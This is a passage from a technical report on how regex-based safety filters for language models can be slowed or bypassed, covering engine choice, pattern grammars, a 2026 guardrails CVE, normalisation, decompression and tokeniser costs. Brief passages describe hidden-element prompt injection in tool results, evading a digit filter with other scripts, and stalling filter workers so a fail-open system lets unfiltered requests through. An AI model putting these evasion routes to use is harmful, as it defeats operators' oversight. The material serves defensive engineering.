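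| Derivatives | .NET 7 | proportional to *n*, but faster than proportional to *m* | stored patterns |

### Which languages have protected engines

How well a programming language's built-in regex engine protects developers depends largely on the language. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined the source code, documentation and issue trackers of nine engines. Their ratings describe versions from around 2024.

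| Language | Defence | Added | On by default? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | Thompson's method | from the start | yes | Safe |
| Go | Thompson's method | from the start | yes | Safe |
| Ruby | memoisation, time limit | 2022 | yes | Partial |
| Java (OpenJDK) | limited caching | 2016 | yes | Partial |
| Perl | caching, cap on steps | not given | yes | Partial |
| PHP | cap on steps | not given | yes | Partial |
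| JavaScript (Node.js) | second engine using Thompson's method | 2020 | no | Partial |
| C# (.NET) | time limit, later derivatives | 2012, 2022 | no | Partial |
| Python | none | – | – | Not Safe |

Several engines rated "partial" have a fallback that doesn't guarantee linear time. Node.js runs JavaScript on Google's V8 engine, and the operator must switch on V8's linear-time matcher with an experimental flag. Even then, V8 can use the old backtracking engine for patterns the matcher doesn't support. Ruby drops memoisation for patterns with certain advanced features and relies on a time limit instead. A developer who adds such a feature to one entry on a deny list can therefore lose the guarantee for that entry without seeing an error. Java's documentation up to version 22 mentioned no defence, and the researchers found the caching only by reading the code. Since engines change between releases,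 an operator should check the installed version, particularly for Node.js and Java.

Bhuiyan and colleagues compared older and current engines, with all defences switched on, on 1,000 flagged patterns. A detector had rated 500 of these exponential and 500 polynomial, a class that includes quadratic growth, and had generated a hostile text for each. The researchers classed a pattern as exponential if the match took more than five seconds with fewer than 500 repetitions of the hostile fragment, and as polynomial if it took that long only with more repetitions, or took more than half a second. All others counted as linear. The defences removed the exponential cases in C# and JavaScript, but not in Ruby or Java.

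These results probably make the engines look better than they are. In ordinary use, a C# or JavaScript program has the defences only if someone has turned them on. The experiment also counted a pattern as "linear" if its match was never slow enough to cross a threshold. A quadratic pattern that took 0.4 seconds on the test text would count as linear but take 40 seconds on a text ten times as long.

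Developers can replace the engine instead of waiting for the language to improve. In their simulated attacks on web servers, the same researchers swapped the standard engines of Python and Node.js for RE2. With hostile texts of 5,000 characters, the swap cut the share of other users' requests that timed out from 75 per cent to zero on a server that used the Python package Semgrep, and from 72 to 14 per cent with the package Black. The researchers could not include one of the ten libraries in the comparison because RE2 caused a stack overflow.

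Changing the engine can also change a filter's verdicts. An earlier study cited by Bhuiyan and colleagues ran patterns in eight programming languages and found differences in results or speed for a quarter of them. Barrière and Pit-Claudel found that V8's linear-time matcher returned a wrong result for the pattern `((a|)(|b))*` and the text "ab". The JavaScript standard requires a match on both letters, but the matcher returned only "a". They have since corrected the error. An operator who changes engines should therefore run the old and new engines on the same collection of texts and review every verdict that differs.

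### Counted repetition

The bound *n* × *m* depends on the size of the state machine, which can be far larger than the pattern the developer typed. Curly brackets specify a number of repetitions, so `a.{1000}` means an a followed by exactly 1,000 more characters. This pattern is 8 characters long, but an engine that uses Thompson's method creates about 1,000 states for it, one for each character counted. A text of 100,000 characters then takes up to 100 million steps, or one second, and the long tool result takes up to 37 seconds. Each extra digit in the repetition count multiplies the work by ten. Nesting has the same effect, since the 17 characters of `((a{10}){10}){10}` also specify 1,000 repetitions.

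Caching helps little here. While searching for an a followed by *k* characters, the matcher has to keep track of which recent characters were a's, because each could start a match. As Turoňová and colleagues explain, the plain state machine for this search has *k* + 1 states, but the deterministic automaton has 2ᵏ⁺¹, or about 2 × 10³⁰¹ for *k* = 1,000. If the a's in a text keep appearing in new arrangements, the matcher keeps reaching new sets of states. It spends time storing sets that it never uses again, empties the cache repeatedly, and eventually continues without one.

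To find out how often this matters in practice, the researchers collected 609,992 patterns from software projects, intrusion detection systems and other sources. Of those their program could process, 8,099 contained counted repetitions with upper bounds totalling more than 20. For each of these, the program searched for up to ten minutes for a text that would force the matcher to create many large sets. The researchers repeated each resulting text until it was about 50 megabytes long, then timed the engines on it. The table gives the results for their best search strategy.

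| Engine | Average time for 50 MB of random text | Patterns above 10 seconds | Patterns above 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| grep | 0.04 seconds | 1,181 | 216 |
| RE2 | 0.14 seconds | 1,116 | 110 |
| Rust | 0.07 seconds | 295 | 96 |
| Python (backtracking) | 0.69 seconds | 1,503 | 218 |

RE2 exceeded ten seconds on about one in seven of these patterns, even though its time remained proportional to the length of the text. Random text of the same length made it exceed ten seconds on only 10 of them. Four older attack generators, all designed for backtracking matchers, succeeded even less often. The counts in the patterns therefore need to be checked even when an engine is rated "safe", and a test that provokes only backtracking is weak evidence about an engine that doesn't backtrack.

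Counts were the main cause of large automata. Only 175 of the 395,752 patterns without counts had automata with more than 1,000 states, compared with 1,600 of the 8,099 patterns with high counts.

For a safety filter, the delay is much smaller than with exponential backtracking. Fifty megabytes is over thirteen times the size of the longest tool result considered here. At 100 seconds per 50 megabytes, matching one pattern would take about a second on the longest reply and about seven seconds on that tool result. An operator can tolerate that for a single pattern, but a deny list with fifty such patterns would take about six minutes on the tool result.

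Better algorithms for counting exist. One prototype in the tests keeps a set of current counts in a register instead of creating a state for each count, so its machine for `.*a.{100}` has only two states. The prototype exceeded ten seconds on 121 of the 8,099 patterns, but on random text it was about nine times slower than RE2. *Fast Matching of Regular Patterns with Synchronizing Counting* (2023), from the same group, develops the idea further. According to Barrière and Pit-Claudel, these methods can make matching time independent of the size of the counts, but they lose the order of preference among possible matches, which an engine needs to report the parts of a match correctly.

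### Finding every match

The linear bound applies to finding a single match. A filter that has to find every match starts a new search after each one, and each search may read to the end of the text, as with `.*a|b` on a text of only b's. In the worst case, this takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 × *m* steps. For the standard example of 100,000 characters and a pattern of size 50, that is 250 billion steps, or about 42 minutes, compared with 0.05 seconds for the first match.

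A filter that only needs to hide sensitive text can do so in one pass. Barrière and Pit-Claudel use a matcher that continues with all its other states after it finds a match, so it records every position where a match ends. If each state also stores the earliest position at which a path to it began, the matcher finds a starting point for every end, still in about *n* × *m* steps. The filter can then hide everything in between. It may hide more than a conventional search would, because it includes overlapping matches. That is seldom a problem when removing private data, but it would be in a program that has to count the matches or replace each with different text.

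### Many patterns over one long text

Deny lists usually contain more than one pattern. If a filter runs 500 patterns of size 50 one after another, it is far too slow, even though each match takes linear time. The longest reply takes up to 12.8 billion steps, or just over two minutes, and the long tool result takes about a quarter of an hour.

The simplest remedy is to join all the patterns into one, separated by vertical bars. With Thompson's method the worst case stays the same, since the sizes add up to 25,000, but on ordinary text most of these states are inactive and take no time. A deterministic automaton benefits more, because it needs only one lookup per character for the whole list. However, each of its sets must now describe the progress of all the patterns together, so two patterns that lead to 1,000 sets each can produce up to a million in combination. A long list can therefore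 fill the cache even if every pattern on it is small.

For a list of fixed words, the Aho–Corasick algorithm avoids this problem. It arranges the words in a tree in which words with the same beginning share a branch. As it reads, it tracks the longest ending of the text so far that is also the beginning of a listed word. Suppose the list contains "drop", "rope" and "open", and the text is "dropen". After four letters, the algorithm reports "drop". No listed word begins with "drope", so it follows a stored link to the next shorter candidate, "rop", adds the "e", and reports "rope". No listed word begins with "ropen", so it follows another link to "ope", adds the "n", and reports "open". It finds all three overlapping words without rereading any text.

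Each character lengthens the remembered ending by at most one letter, and each fallback shortens it by at least one, so there can't be more fallbacks than characters. The algorithm therefore makes at most 2*n* moves on a text of *n* characters, however many words are on the list. Its memory use depends on the total length of the words, not on the length of the text. Only reporting the matches can add to the work, and a filter that blocks at the first match avoids that.

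The algorithm can also speed up a list of regular expressions. Many patterns can match only if the text contains a fixed string, such as DROP in the pattern for the database command. The filter can search for all these strings in one pass and then run only the patterns whose strings it found. This saves a lot of time on ordinary text but none in the worst case, because an attacker can write a page that contains all the strings.

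Hyperscan, an engine from Intel, combines several of these ideas. It compiles a list of patterns together, searches for fixed strings with fast specialised methods, and uses a form of Thompson's method for the parts that need it. In the tests by Turoňová and colleagues it was the most robust engine, with only three of the 8,099 patterns taking more than ten seconds and none more than 100. In 543 cases, however, the texts slowed it to between a tenth and a fiftieth of its usual speed. The researchers then adapted their generator to the intrusion detection system Snort, which can use Hyperscan, and selected 1,112 patterns with high counts from its published rules. Although security experts had written these rules and tested them in production, some texts slowed the matching by a few orders of magnitude. Matching many patterns at once reduces the time needed to check a long deny list, but a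 large count in one of the patterns can still make matching slow.

### Lookarounds in linear time

A lookaround is a condition on the text next to a match. A lookahead checks the text after the match, and a lookbehind checks the text before it. For example, the lookahead in `[0-9]+(?= dollars)` restricts matches to numbers followed by the word "dollars", without including that word in the match. Linear-time engines traditionally supported neither kind, so a developer who needed one had to use a backtracking engine. Barrière and Pit-Claudel found lookarounds in about 5 per cent of some 1.5 million patterns, so the lack of support is an obstacle to changing engines.

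Their algorithm checks the lookarounds before it matches the main pattern. It makes one pass over the text for each lookaround and records every position where the condition holds. For a lookahead, this pass runs from the end of the text to the beginning, with the condition reversed. In the example, it marks each position followed by " dollars". If one lookaround contains another, the algorithm processes the inner one first. After these passes, it matches the main pattern in the usual way and consults the record whenever it reaches a lookaround. A final pass is needed only to extract text from inside the lookarounds.

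The conditions are parts of the pattern, so their sizes add up to no more than *m*, and the total time remains proportional to *n* × *m*. The record takes one bit per character for each lookaround. For three lookarounds and the long tool result, that is about 1.4 megabytes, far less than a full memoisation table. But the backward pass requires the complete text, so a filter that checks a reply while the model is still writing it must wait for the end before it can use the method for lookaheads.

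Lookbehinds are easier because they depend only on text that the matcher has already read. If the program doesn't need to extract anything from inside them, the algorithm can run their state machines alongside the main one and keep only the results for the current position, so it can work on a stream without storing the whole text. The researchers tested it with the pattern `b(a(?<=ba*))*` on a `b` followed by more and more `a`s. The new algorithm read the text once, while V8's backtracking engine took quadratic time because it read back to the beginning at every `a` to check the condition.

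By June 2024, V8 had adopted this method for lookbehinds in its linear-time matcher, which was still off by default in Node.js. The general algorithm, which also handles lookaheads, existed only in the researchers' prototype. They wrote that RE2 and Rust could also adopt the lookbehind method, because it doesn't depend on features specific to JavaScript. To extract text from inside a lookaround, however, the general algorithm relies on JavaScript's rule that each new round of a repetition erases what the previous round captured.

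## Pattern languages that leave out the costly features

A fast matching method helps only if it can handle everything in the pattern language. RE2 and Rust's regex library therefore reject some constructs that Python and JavaScript accept. A language with such omissions or limits is a restricted pattern grammar. It lets an operator catch some problems early, because a pattern outside the grammar fails to load, before it is run on any text.

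Bormann and Bray (2023) define one such grammar in *I-Regexp*, the internet standard RFC 9485. They designed it for JSONPath, a query language for JSON data, after the JSONPath working group failed to find a regex specification that worked across the popular libraries. An I-Regexp pattern can only test whether a text matches. Bormann and Bray argue that regex libraries became more prone to bugs and denial-of-service attacks as they gained features for extracting and replacing text, and that a smaller language is less vulnerable.

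### Four constructs and their cost

In the table, *n* is again the length of the text and *m* the size of the pattern. The last column gives the best known worst-case bound for a single match.

| Construct | Example | RE2 | Rust | I-Regexp | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested repetition | `(aa*)*` | yes | yes | yes | *n* × *m* |
| Counted repetition | `a{2,4}` | yes, with a limit | yes, with a limit | yes, limits optional | *n* × *m*, with every repetition counted in *m* |
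| Lookaround | `a(?=b)` | no | no | no | *n* × *m* |
| Backreference | `(a*)\1` | no | no | no | *n*² × *m*² for one common form, far more in general |

Nested repetition describes lists, such as any number of words that each consist of any number of letters. A backtracking matcher can take exponential time on it, but it does not slow a linear-time matcher, so all three languages allow it. A developer could therefore check every pattern against the I-Regexp standard, run the valid ones in Python's backtracking engine, and still get exponential matching times, because `(aa*)*` is a valid I-Regexp. Bormann and Bray write that the language allows implementations that generally run in linear time, if their developers take care, but the standard does not supply one.

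Counted repetition matches items of known length. For example, `[0-9]{16}` matches the 16 digits of a payment card. Pigweed's *RE2 regular expression syntax reference* lists it among RE2's repetitions, but RE2 rejects counts above 1,000. Counted repetition uses more computing resources because most engines create extra states for each repetition.

A lookahead that requires certain text to follow can always be translated into an ordinary regex. But Nogami and Terauchi (2025) point out in *Efficient Matching of Some Fundamental Regular Expressions with Backreferences* that the equivalent state machine can be enormous, so translation is not a general solution. According to its documentation (docs.rs, *Crate regex*), Rust's regex library omits lookarounds and backreferences because nobody knows how to implement them efficiently. That remains true of backreferences, but researchers have since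 found methods for lookarounds that take *n* × *m* steps.

### Why backreferences are hard

A backreference matches another copy of text that an earlier group captured. For example, `([a-z]+) \1` finds a doubled word such as "the the". A state machine would have to store the first word to compare it with the second, and its only memory is its current state. It would need a separate state for each possible word, which means 676 states for two-letter words and about 12 million for five-letter words. Because the pattern doesn't limit the word's length, no finite number of states is enough.

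A program can instead try every piece of the text as the captured word. Once it fixes a candidate, the backreference becomes ordinary text, and the match takes about *n* × *m* steps. But a text of *n* characters contains *n*(*n* + 1)/2 pieces, so the total is proportional to *n*³ × *m*. With *k* groups, the program must choose a start and an end for each, which gives about *n*²ᵏ combinations and *n*²ᵏ⁺¹ × *m* steps. Nogami and Terauchi report no better bound for the general case. With two groups, a text of 100 characters could take 10 billion steps for each unit of pattern size, or 100 seconds at 100 million steps per second.

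Matching patterns with backreferences is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Captured text can store the choices in a logic puzzle. The group `(x?)` captures either an x or nothing, so twenty such groups record twenty yes-or-no choices, and later backreferences can impose conditions on the combination. In the worst case, a matcher may have to search about a million combinations, and each further group doubles the number.

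Some backreferences are harmless because the group can capture only a few strings. The pattern `(["'])[a-z]*\1` matches a word in double or single quotation marks if both marks are the same. A developer can write out both cases as `"[a-z]*"|'[a-z]*'` and use any linear-time engine.

Nogami and Terauchi found a faster algorithm for patterns with one captured group and one later reference to it. It tests candidates for the group together when they begin at the same places in the text. In "mississimiss", for example, every "mis" is followed by an s, so the algorithm can test "mis" and "miss" in one pass. A text can contain about *n*² repeated pieces, but at most *n* − 1 that can't be extended in this way, and the algorithm needs only one pass for each of those. Each pass takes up to *n* × *m*² steps, for a total of up to *n*² × *m*². In a collection of patterns from JavaScript and Python packages,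 they found that 1,659 of the 2,909 regexes with backreferences, or 57 per cent, had one captured group and one reference to it.

That is much faster than cubic time, but still too slow for a filter on long outputs. Even ignoring the factor for pattern size, a quadratic-time match would take about 44 minutes on the longest reply from GPT-6 Astra. Leaving out backreferences, as RE2 does, therefore still makes sense for a safety filter, even though more than half of the backreferences in use now have a better algorithm.

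### Why the grammar needs a size limit

Even without lookarounds and backreferences, a short pattern can become very large when the engine compiles it into states. The 23 characters of `((a{1000}){1000}){1000}` describe a billion repetitions of `a`. If each repetition takes one state of only one byte, the compiled pattern fills a gigabyte of memory before the engine has read any text. A limit on pattern length would not prevent this.

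Bormann and Bray suggest that implementations forbid counts inside other counts, forbid very large counts, or detect and reject excessive use of resources. The first two rules are easy to check, but even together they allow patterns that are slow to match. Suppose an operator accepts patterns of up to 1,000 characters, forbids nested counts and allows no count above 99. A group of 994 characters followed by `{99}` still produces about 98,000 states. On a text of 100,000 characters, that pattern could take almost 10 billion steps, or about 98 seconds. Measuring the compiled pattern directly is safer.

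Rust's library does this. Its source code, as shown on codebrowser.dev, has separate settings for the size of the compiled pattern, the size of the cache used during matching, and how deeply a pattern can nest. The limit on compiled size also catches patterns that are large for reasons other than a high repetition count. According to docs.rs, `\w`, which stands for any character that can occur in a word, matches about 140,000 characters by default because it covers all writing systems, so the short pattern `\w{100}` compiles into quite a large one.

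A developer can make such patterns smaller by listing only the unaccented Latin letters, the digits 0 to 9 and the underscore, but this changes what the filter catches. In Rust, the digit symbol `\d` matches digits from other scripts that `[0-9]` misses. If a filter uses `[0-9]` to find telephone numbers, a model can get a number past it by writing the digits in another script, unless an earlier step converts them.

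An operator can work out a limit on the total pattern size of the entire deny list from the time available. If a filter runs 100 million steps per second and must finish in one second, the limit is about 195 for the longest reply of 512,000 characters. For a tool result of 3.7 million characters, it is only 27, and the card-number pattern alone takes up 16 of that. On ordinary text most states are inactive, so an operator may reasonably accept a larger total and add a time limit for the rare text that needs one.

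### Rewriting a rule that uses a lookahead

Filter authors use lookarounds and backreferences to fit an entire rule on one line. Without these features, they have to write a plain pattern and add a check in code. That is usually possible, but the obvious rewrite can change the rule's meaning.

Suppose a filter should block database commands that empty a whole table. `DELETE FROM users` removes every row, but `DELETE FROM users WHERE id = 5` removes only rows whose id is 5. The rule could be `DELETE FROM(?![^;]*WHERE)`. The `(?!` begins a negative lookahead, a pattern that the following text must not match, and `[^;]*` matches any number of characters other than semicolons. The rule therefore matches any `DELETE FROM` with no `WHERE` before the next semicolon.

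For a simple rewrite, the author can search for `DELETE FROM[^;]*`, which matches everything up to the next semicolon, and have the code block any match that doesn't contain WHERE. This works when a semicolon ends each command. But some database systems accept commands without semicolons, and then one match can include two commands. If the first has a WHERE and the second doesn't, the code finds the WHERE and lets both through.

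A better rewrite searches for `DELETE FROM|WHERE|;` and goes through the matches in order. When the code finds a DELETE, it sets a flag for a missing WHERE, and it clears the flag when it finds one. If it reaches a semicolon, another DELETE or the end of the text while the flag is set, it blocks.

| Commands, with a line break but no semicolon between them | Lookahead | Simple rewrite | Better rewrite |
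|---|---|---|---|
| one DELETE without WHERE | block | block | block |
| one DELETE with WHERE | allow | allow | allow |
| first with WHERE, second without | block | allow | block |
| first without WHERE, second with | allow | allow | block |

In the last row, the lookahead rule is wrong because it treats the second command's WHERE as a condition on the first. The better rewrite corrects this, so its results differ from the original's. It also reads each part of the text only once, and the code has to store only whether a WHERE is missing.

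### Rewriting a rule that uses a backreference

Web pages can contain elements that browsers don't display, and an attacker can hide commands to a model in them. A filter on tool results could search for these elements with `<([a-z]+) hidden>.*</\1>`, setting the dot to match line breaks too. The backreference `\1` requires the closing tag to have the same name as the opening tag.

The obvious rewrite, `<([a-z]+) hidden>.*</([a-z]+)>` followed by code that compares the two names, can miss hidden elements. On the page `<div hidden>secret <b>text</b></div><p>Hello</p>`, the greedy star matches up to the last closing tag, so the code compares "div" with "p" and lets the page through. A lazy star stops at the first closing tag, so the code compares "div" with "b" and again lets the page through. The matcher returns only one way of matching, whereas the original rule makes a backtracking matcher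 keep looking until it finds two equal names.

To preserve the meaning, the author can search for each hidden opening tag and then for a later closing tag with the same name. This gives the right verdicts but can take quadratic time. A page of 3.7 million characters can hold 370,000 copies of `<b hidden>`, and if none has a closing tag, every search runs to the end of the page. That makes about 680 billion steps, or almost two hours. A faster program first scans the page once and records the position of the last closing tag of each name. It then checks whether any hidden opening tag comes before the last closing tag of the same name. This gives the same verdict as the original rule in roughly linear time.

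Pattern writers therefore give up more than short notation. Because a deny list is data, an operator can change it without releasing new software, but a check written in code needs its own review and its own tests on long texts. The matcher also has to report positions, which adds to its work.

I-Regexp reports no positions, so neither rewrite would work with it. It is also easy to misuse for searching, because a pattern has to match the entire text. A rule that finds DROP TABLE anywhere in a reply becomes `(.|\n|\r)*DROP[ \t\n\r]+TABLE(.|\n|\r)*`, where `\n` and `\r` are line breaks and `\t` is a tab. With `.*` at each end instead, the rule misses the command in any reply that has a line break before or after it, because the dot doesn't match line breaks. The rule also has to list the white space characters because I-Regexp lacks `\s`, the usual symbol for them. Bormann and Bray left out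 `\s`, `\d` and `\w` because their meaning varies so much between libraries.

### What hosted and commercial filters accept

A customer of a hosted filter can't choose the engine and has to write patterns in the language the provider supports. Google Cloud specifies RE2 syntax for custom patterns in its data loss prevention service, which searches text for sensitive information, so customers can't use either of the original rules above. They can ask the service to report up to three captured groups instead of the entire match, but they have to compare the groups in their own code.

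Bifrost, a gateway that passes requests between applications and models, has made the same choice. According to Bifrost's *Custom Regex*, the gateway's filter for requests and responses uses Go's RE2-compatible engine, which doesn't support lookaheads, lookbehinds or backreferences. The server checks every pattern, and its result overrides that of any other check that has accepted the pattern.

ByteChef, which makes a platform for building agents, instead accepts Java's regular expressions, including a form with JavaScript-style flags. It limits the length of the pattern and the number of characters the matcher may read during one match, and it aborts any match that exceeds the second limit. Patterns can therefore use features that RE2 leaves out, but one that loads without error can still fail on a particular text. With RE2 syntax, an unsupported construct causes an error before the filter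 goes into use.

### Patterns that arrive with the request

Limits on patterns matter more when the operator doesn't write the patterns. A flaw disclosed in July 2026 involved a safety filter that took its patterns from the same requests as the texts it checked.

The filter was guardrails-detectors, a component of Red Hat OpenShift AI, a platform on which companies run AI models. According to Red Hat's bug report, *CVE-2026-15154 guardrails-detectors* (2026), a request to the component contained the texts to check and a list of patterns. If the component didn't recognise an entry on the list as the name of a built-in pattern, it treated the entry as a regex and ran it in Python's standard engine. It did not limit the matching time, the length or complexity of the pattern, or the length of the text.

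A sender could therefore choose both a slow pattern and the text that made it slow. At the speed assumed earlier, a textbook nested repetition takes about 130 days on a 51-character text. While such a match ran, it used all of one worker's processor time (a worker is a process that handles requests). The component started with four workers, so four simultaneous requests were enough to stop it.

The outcome then depended on the orchestrator, the program that passes requests to the component and acts on the results. If the operator had set it to fail closed, nobody could use the model. If it was set to fail open, users could reach the model without a filter, so an attacker only needed a text that kept all four workers busy, not one that fooled the patterns.

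Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15154* rates the flaw's severity at 6.5 out of 10. Its explanation mentions both an outage and a bypass of the filter, but the score reflects only the loss of availability and includes no effect on confidentiality or integrity. The score probably understates the problem for an operator whose system fails open.

The score is moderate partly because end users don't normally call the component directly. An attacker has to be on an adjacent network, which in practice can include other software on the same cluster, the group of machines that run the platform. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15044*, a record of a related flaw, the platform's filter and orchestrator services accepted unencrypted requests without authentication by default, and any program running alongside them could send one. An agent that can run commands in such a program would have the network access an attacker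 needs.

Developers introduced the flaw when they moved the built-in detectors to Python. It never appeared in a numbered release of the open-source project, but Red Hat's product contained it because Red Hat took the code from the main development branch. An internal security audit found the flaw. Red Hat labels the audit "Project Glasswing (Mythos)", presumably after Anthropic's Mythos models. The official vulnerability record, Red Hat's *Guardrails-detectors* (2026), dates the report to 26 June and the disclosure to 8 July. An assessment that day by the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation. The record now includes fixed versions for three release lines of OpenShift AI, and Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:53263* announced the update for one of them, version 3.3.6, on 11 August.

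A check against the I-Regexp grammar would not have prevented the attack, because the grammar allows nested repetition. A limit on pattern length would not have helped much, since a dangerous pattern can be shorter than ten characters. Running the patterns in RE2 would have prevented exponential running time, but the component would also have needed a limit on text length, because it searched for every match, which can take quadratic time even in a linear-time engine. If applications don't need to define new patterns, the simplest protection is to accept only the names of patterns the operator has already approved.

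The same mistake occurs in other software that checks untrusted data. CIRCL (2026) lists a flaw in ajv, a JavaScript library that checks whether JSON data has the required form. When an optional feature was on, versions before 8.18.0 could take a pattern from data supplied at runtime and pass it unchecked to JavaScript's regex engine. An attacker could therefore supply both the pattern and the text it was matched against.

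### Patterns that are not valid at all

A pattern supplied from outside can also stop a program before any matching begins. vLLM, which runs language models, lets a client send a regex that the model's output has to follow. This feature, called structured output, helps when another program has to read the reply. GitHub's *vLLM allows clients to crash the openai server with invalid regex* (2025) reports that an invalid regex, such as one with an unclosed parenthesis, could crash the server. The advisory classifies the flaw as an uncaught exception, an error that the program doesn't handle.

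Red Hat's *CVE-2025-48943 vllm* (2025) lists versions from 0.8.0 up to, but not including, 0.9.0 as affected. The entry describes the flaw as ReDoS, although slow matching did not cause it. Neither a linear-time engine nor a time limit on matching would have prevented the crash. The server needed code to catch the error and reject only the faulty request.

Restricted grammars make this kind of error more common. A lookahead that worked in Python is invalid in RE2, and a pattern over the size limit fails to compile even if its syntax is correct. A filter that adopts these restrictions therefore needs a rule for patterns it can't load. ByteChef treats a bad pattern as an operator's mistake and blocks the request until someone corrects the pattern. According to its documentation, letting requests through a broken detector would be worse. Blocking is a sensible default for patterns the operator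 wrote. If a client supplied the pattern, the filter should reject only that client's request, since otherwise one client's typo could block everyone.

### Patterns written by language models

Developers increasingly ask language models to write their regular expressions, and the results can have the same faults as hand-written ones. Siddiq, Zhang and Santos tested this in *Understanding Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS)*, a study presented in 2024. They started with 4,128 patterns from a public website, removed those that were wrong or poorly described, and added test strings. This left 762 tasks, most with 25 strings that a correct pattern had to accept or reject. Three models then each wrote ten patterns per task for every combination of two versions of the instructions and six settings for randomness, for a total of 274,320 patterns.

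GPT-3.5 did best at writing patterns that were both correct and safe. The models' slow patterns were mostly polynomial, as were the flaws that developers had fixed in real projects. The short strings that developers use to check correctness rarely reveal this kind of slowness.

The study tested a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and two models with only 1.3 billion and 220 million parameters, so its results are weak evidence of how often a 2026 model writes a slow pattern. Newer models may well avoid the textbook cases, but an operator who loads generated patterns into an engine such as RE2, with a limit on compiled size, doesn't have to rely on that. A human reviewer may also miss a slow pattern. Siddiq and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which only 38 per cent of developers knew that regular expressions could cause denial of service.

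## The cost of decoding, tokenising and parsing before the check

A filter with a linear-time matcher and a short deny list can still stall before it runs its first pattern. It first has to normalise the characters, decode any encoded content, and parse any markup or structured data. If a classifier or language model will read the text, the filter also has to split it into tokens. Each of these steps can take far longer than the matching, or turn a short text into a very long one.

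### How far normalisation can expand a text

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often allows the same text to be written in several ways. An "é" can be one character, or an "e" followed by a combining accent, and a pattern written with one version misses the other. Normalisation converts all versions into one. The NFC form joins letters and accents where it can. NFKC also replaces many special characters with plainer ones, such as full-width letters with ordinary letters, which makes disguised words easier to find. It does not convert Arabic-Indic or Devanagari digits, so a filter that looks for `[0-9]` needs a separate conversion for those.

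Unicode normalisation can lengthen the text. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization*, NFC can triple its length, and NFKC can make it 18 times as long in characters, or 11 times as long in bytes of UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web. The largest NFKC expansion comes from a single Arabic character that stands for a whole phrase. A tool result of 3.7 million such characters would become 66.6 million characters long. A linear-time matcher with a pattern of size 50 would need up to 33 seconds instead of just under two, and any quadratic step would take 324 times as long.

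A limit on the incoming text doesn't prevent this expansion. A filter that accepts 1,048,576 bytes, the default in *Regex Guardrails*, can receive about 350,000 of these characters, which NFKC would turn into 11.5 million bytes. The filter should therefore count characters as it writes the normalised text, and stop at a second limit. A limit of twice the incoming length would hardly affect honest users, because ordinary text barely grows.

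Normalisation also sorts the combining marks that follow a letter. Ordinary letters have one or two marks, but an attacker can attach 100,000 to one letter. A simple sort that swaps neighbouring marks could take about 5 billion steps, or 50 seconds at 100 million steps per second. A cap of 30 marks per letter would prevent this and affect little except decorative text.

The Unicode Consortium describes a quick check that looks up each character in a table and skips normalisation where the text doesn't need it. This saves time on most text but not on text written to fail it. The consortium also warns that NFKC normalisation loses information. For example, it turns "x²" into "x2", so a filter should check a normalised copy and pass on the original.

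### Encoded and compressed content

Base64 writes arbitrary data in ordinary characters, using four characters for every three bytes, so the decoded text is at most three quarters as long as the encoded text. Even if the filter has to decode many nested layers, their total length is less than four times the original length. The work is linear if the filter decodes each block once, but quadratic if it tries to decode from every character to the end of the text.

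Compressed data grows when the filter unpacks it. DEFLATE, the method used in most ZIP files, replaces repeated text with instructions to copy earlier text. The shortest instruction takes two bits and produces 258 bytes, so the output can be about 1,032 times as long as the input. A tool result of 3.7 million Base64 characters holds about 2.8 megabytes of compressed data, which could unpack to 2.9 gigabytes.

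The filter should count bytes as they come out of the decompressor and stop at a fixed limit. It can't rely on the size stated in the file, because the attacker may have written it. The limit should cover every layer and every later step, because their expansion factors multiply. If the unpacked text consists of the Arabic character above, each compressed byte can become more than 11,000 bytes after NFKC.

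A fixed limit on total decompressed size, say 20 megabytes, would be better than a limit on the ratio of output to input. An ordinary server log with thousands of nearly identical lines can compress to a hundredth of its size, and a strict ratio limit would block it even if it were small. The fixed limit blocks only large attachments. Some of these are legitimate data sets, which an operator could withhold from the model while letting the rest of the tool result through.

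### Why one long word can stall a tokeniser

Most language models read text that a tokeniser has split using byte-pair encoding. The tokeniser starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces, following a ranked list of tokens. GitHub's *So many tokens, so little time* illustrates this with the text "abacbb" and the list a, b, c, ac, bb, ab, acbb.

| Current pieces | Next token to form |
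|---|---|
| a, b, a, c, b, b | ac |
| a, b, ac, b, b | bb |
| a, b, ac, bb | ab |
| ab, ac, bb | acbb |
| ab, acbb | none |

The pair "ab" comes first in the text, but the tokeniser forms "ac" first because "ac" ranks higher on the list. A simple program therefore checks every neighbouring pair before each merge. On *n* bytes, it checks *n* − 1 pairs, then *n* − 2, and so on, up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 in total. An unbroken string of 100,000 letters can take about 5 billion steps, or 50 seconds. A string as long as the longest reply from GPT-6 Astra can take 22 minutes.

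This computation is harder to notice with ordinary text because most tokenisers first use a regex to split the text into words, numbers, punctuation and white space, and then merge only within each piece. *What Makes LLM Tokenization Slow?*, a programmer's account of rebuilding the tokeniser of the older model GPT-2, reports that the pieces in eight megabytes of program code averaged 4.5 bytes and the longest was 89 bytes. However, a run of letters with no spaces stays in one piece.

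l0rinc (2024), a contributor to OpenAI's tokeniser tiktoken, reported that a single word of 20,000 characters could take several seconds. On files of such words, tiktoken processed about 195,000 bytes per second, compared with 7.9 million on a large mixed collection. The regex that cuts the text can also be slow. In *Add possessive quantifiers to avoid catastrophic backtracking*, the same contributor fixed a crash by using repetitions that never give back characters they have matched. The project accepted that change in October 2024.

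Willison's *A warning about tiktoken, BPE, and OpenAI models* advises developers to truncate text to a character limit before passing it to tiktoken. This protects a program that only counts tokens for billing, but a safety filter that does it leaves the end of the text unchecked unless it also blocks the part it cuts off.

### Faster ways to merge

Many tokenisers now keep the possible merges in a heap, a structure that supplies the highest-ranked merge without searching all the others. Each merge affects only the pairs on either side of it, so the program adds the new pairs and discards outdated entries when they reach the top of the heap. The time grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, which for 100,000 letters means on the order of 2 million steps instead of 5 billion.

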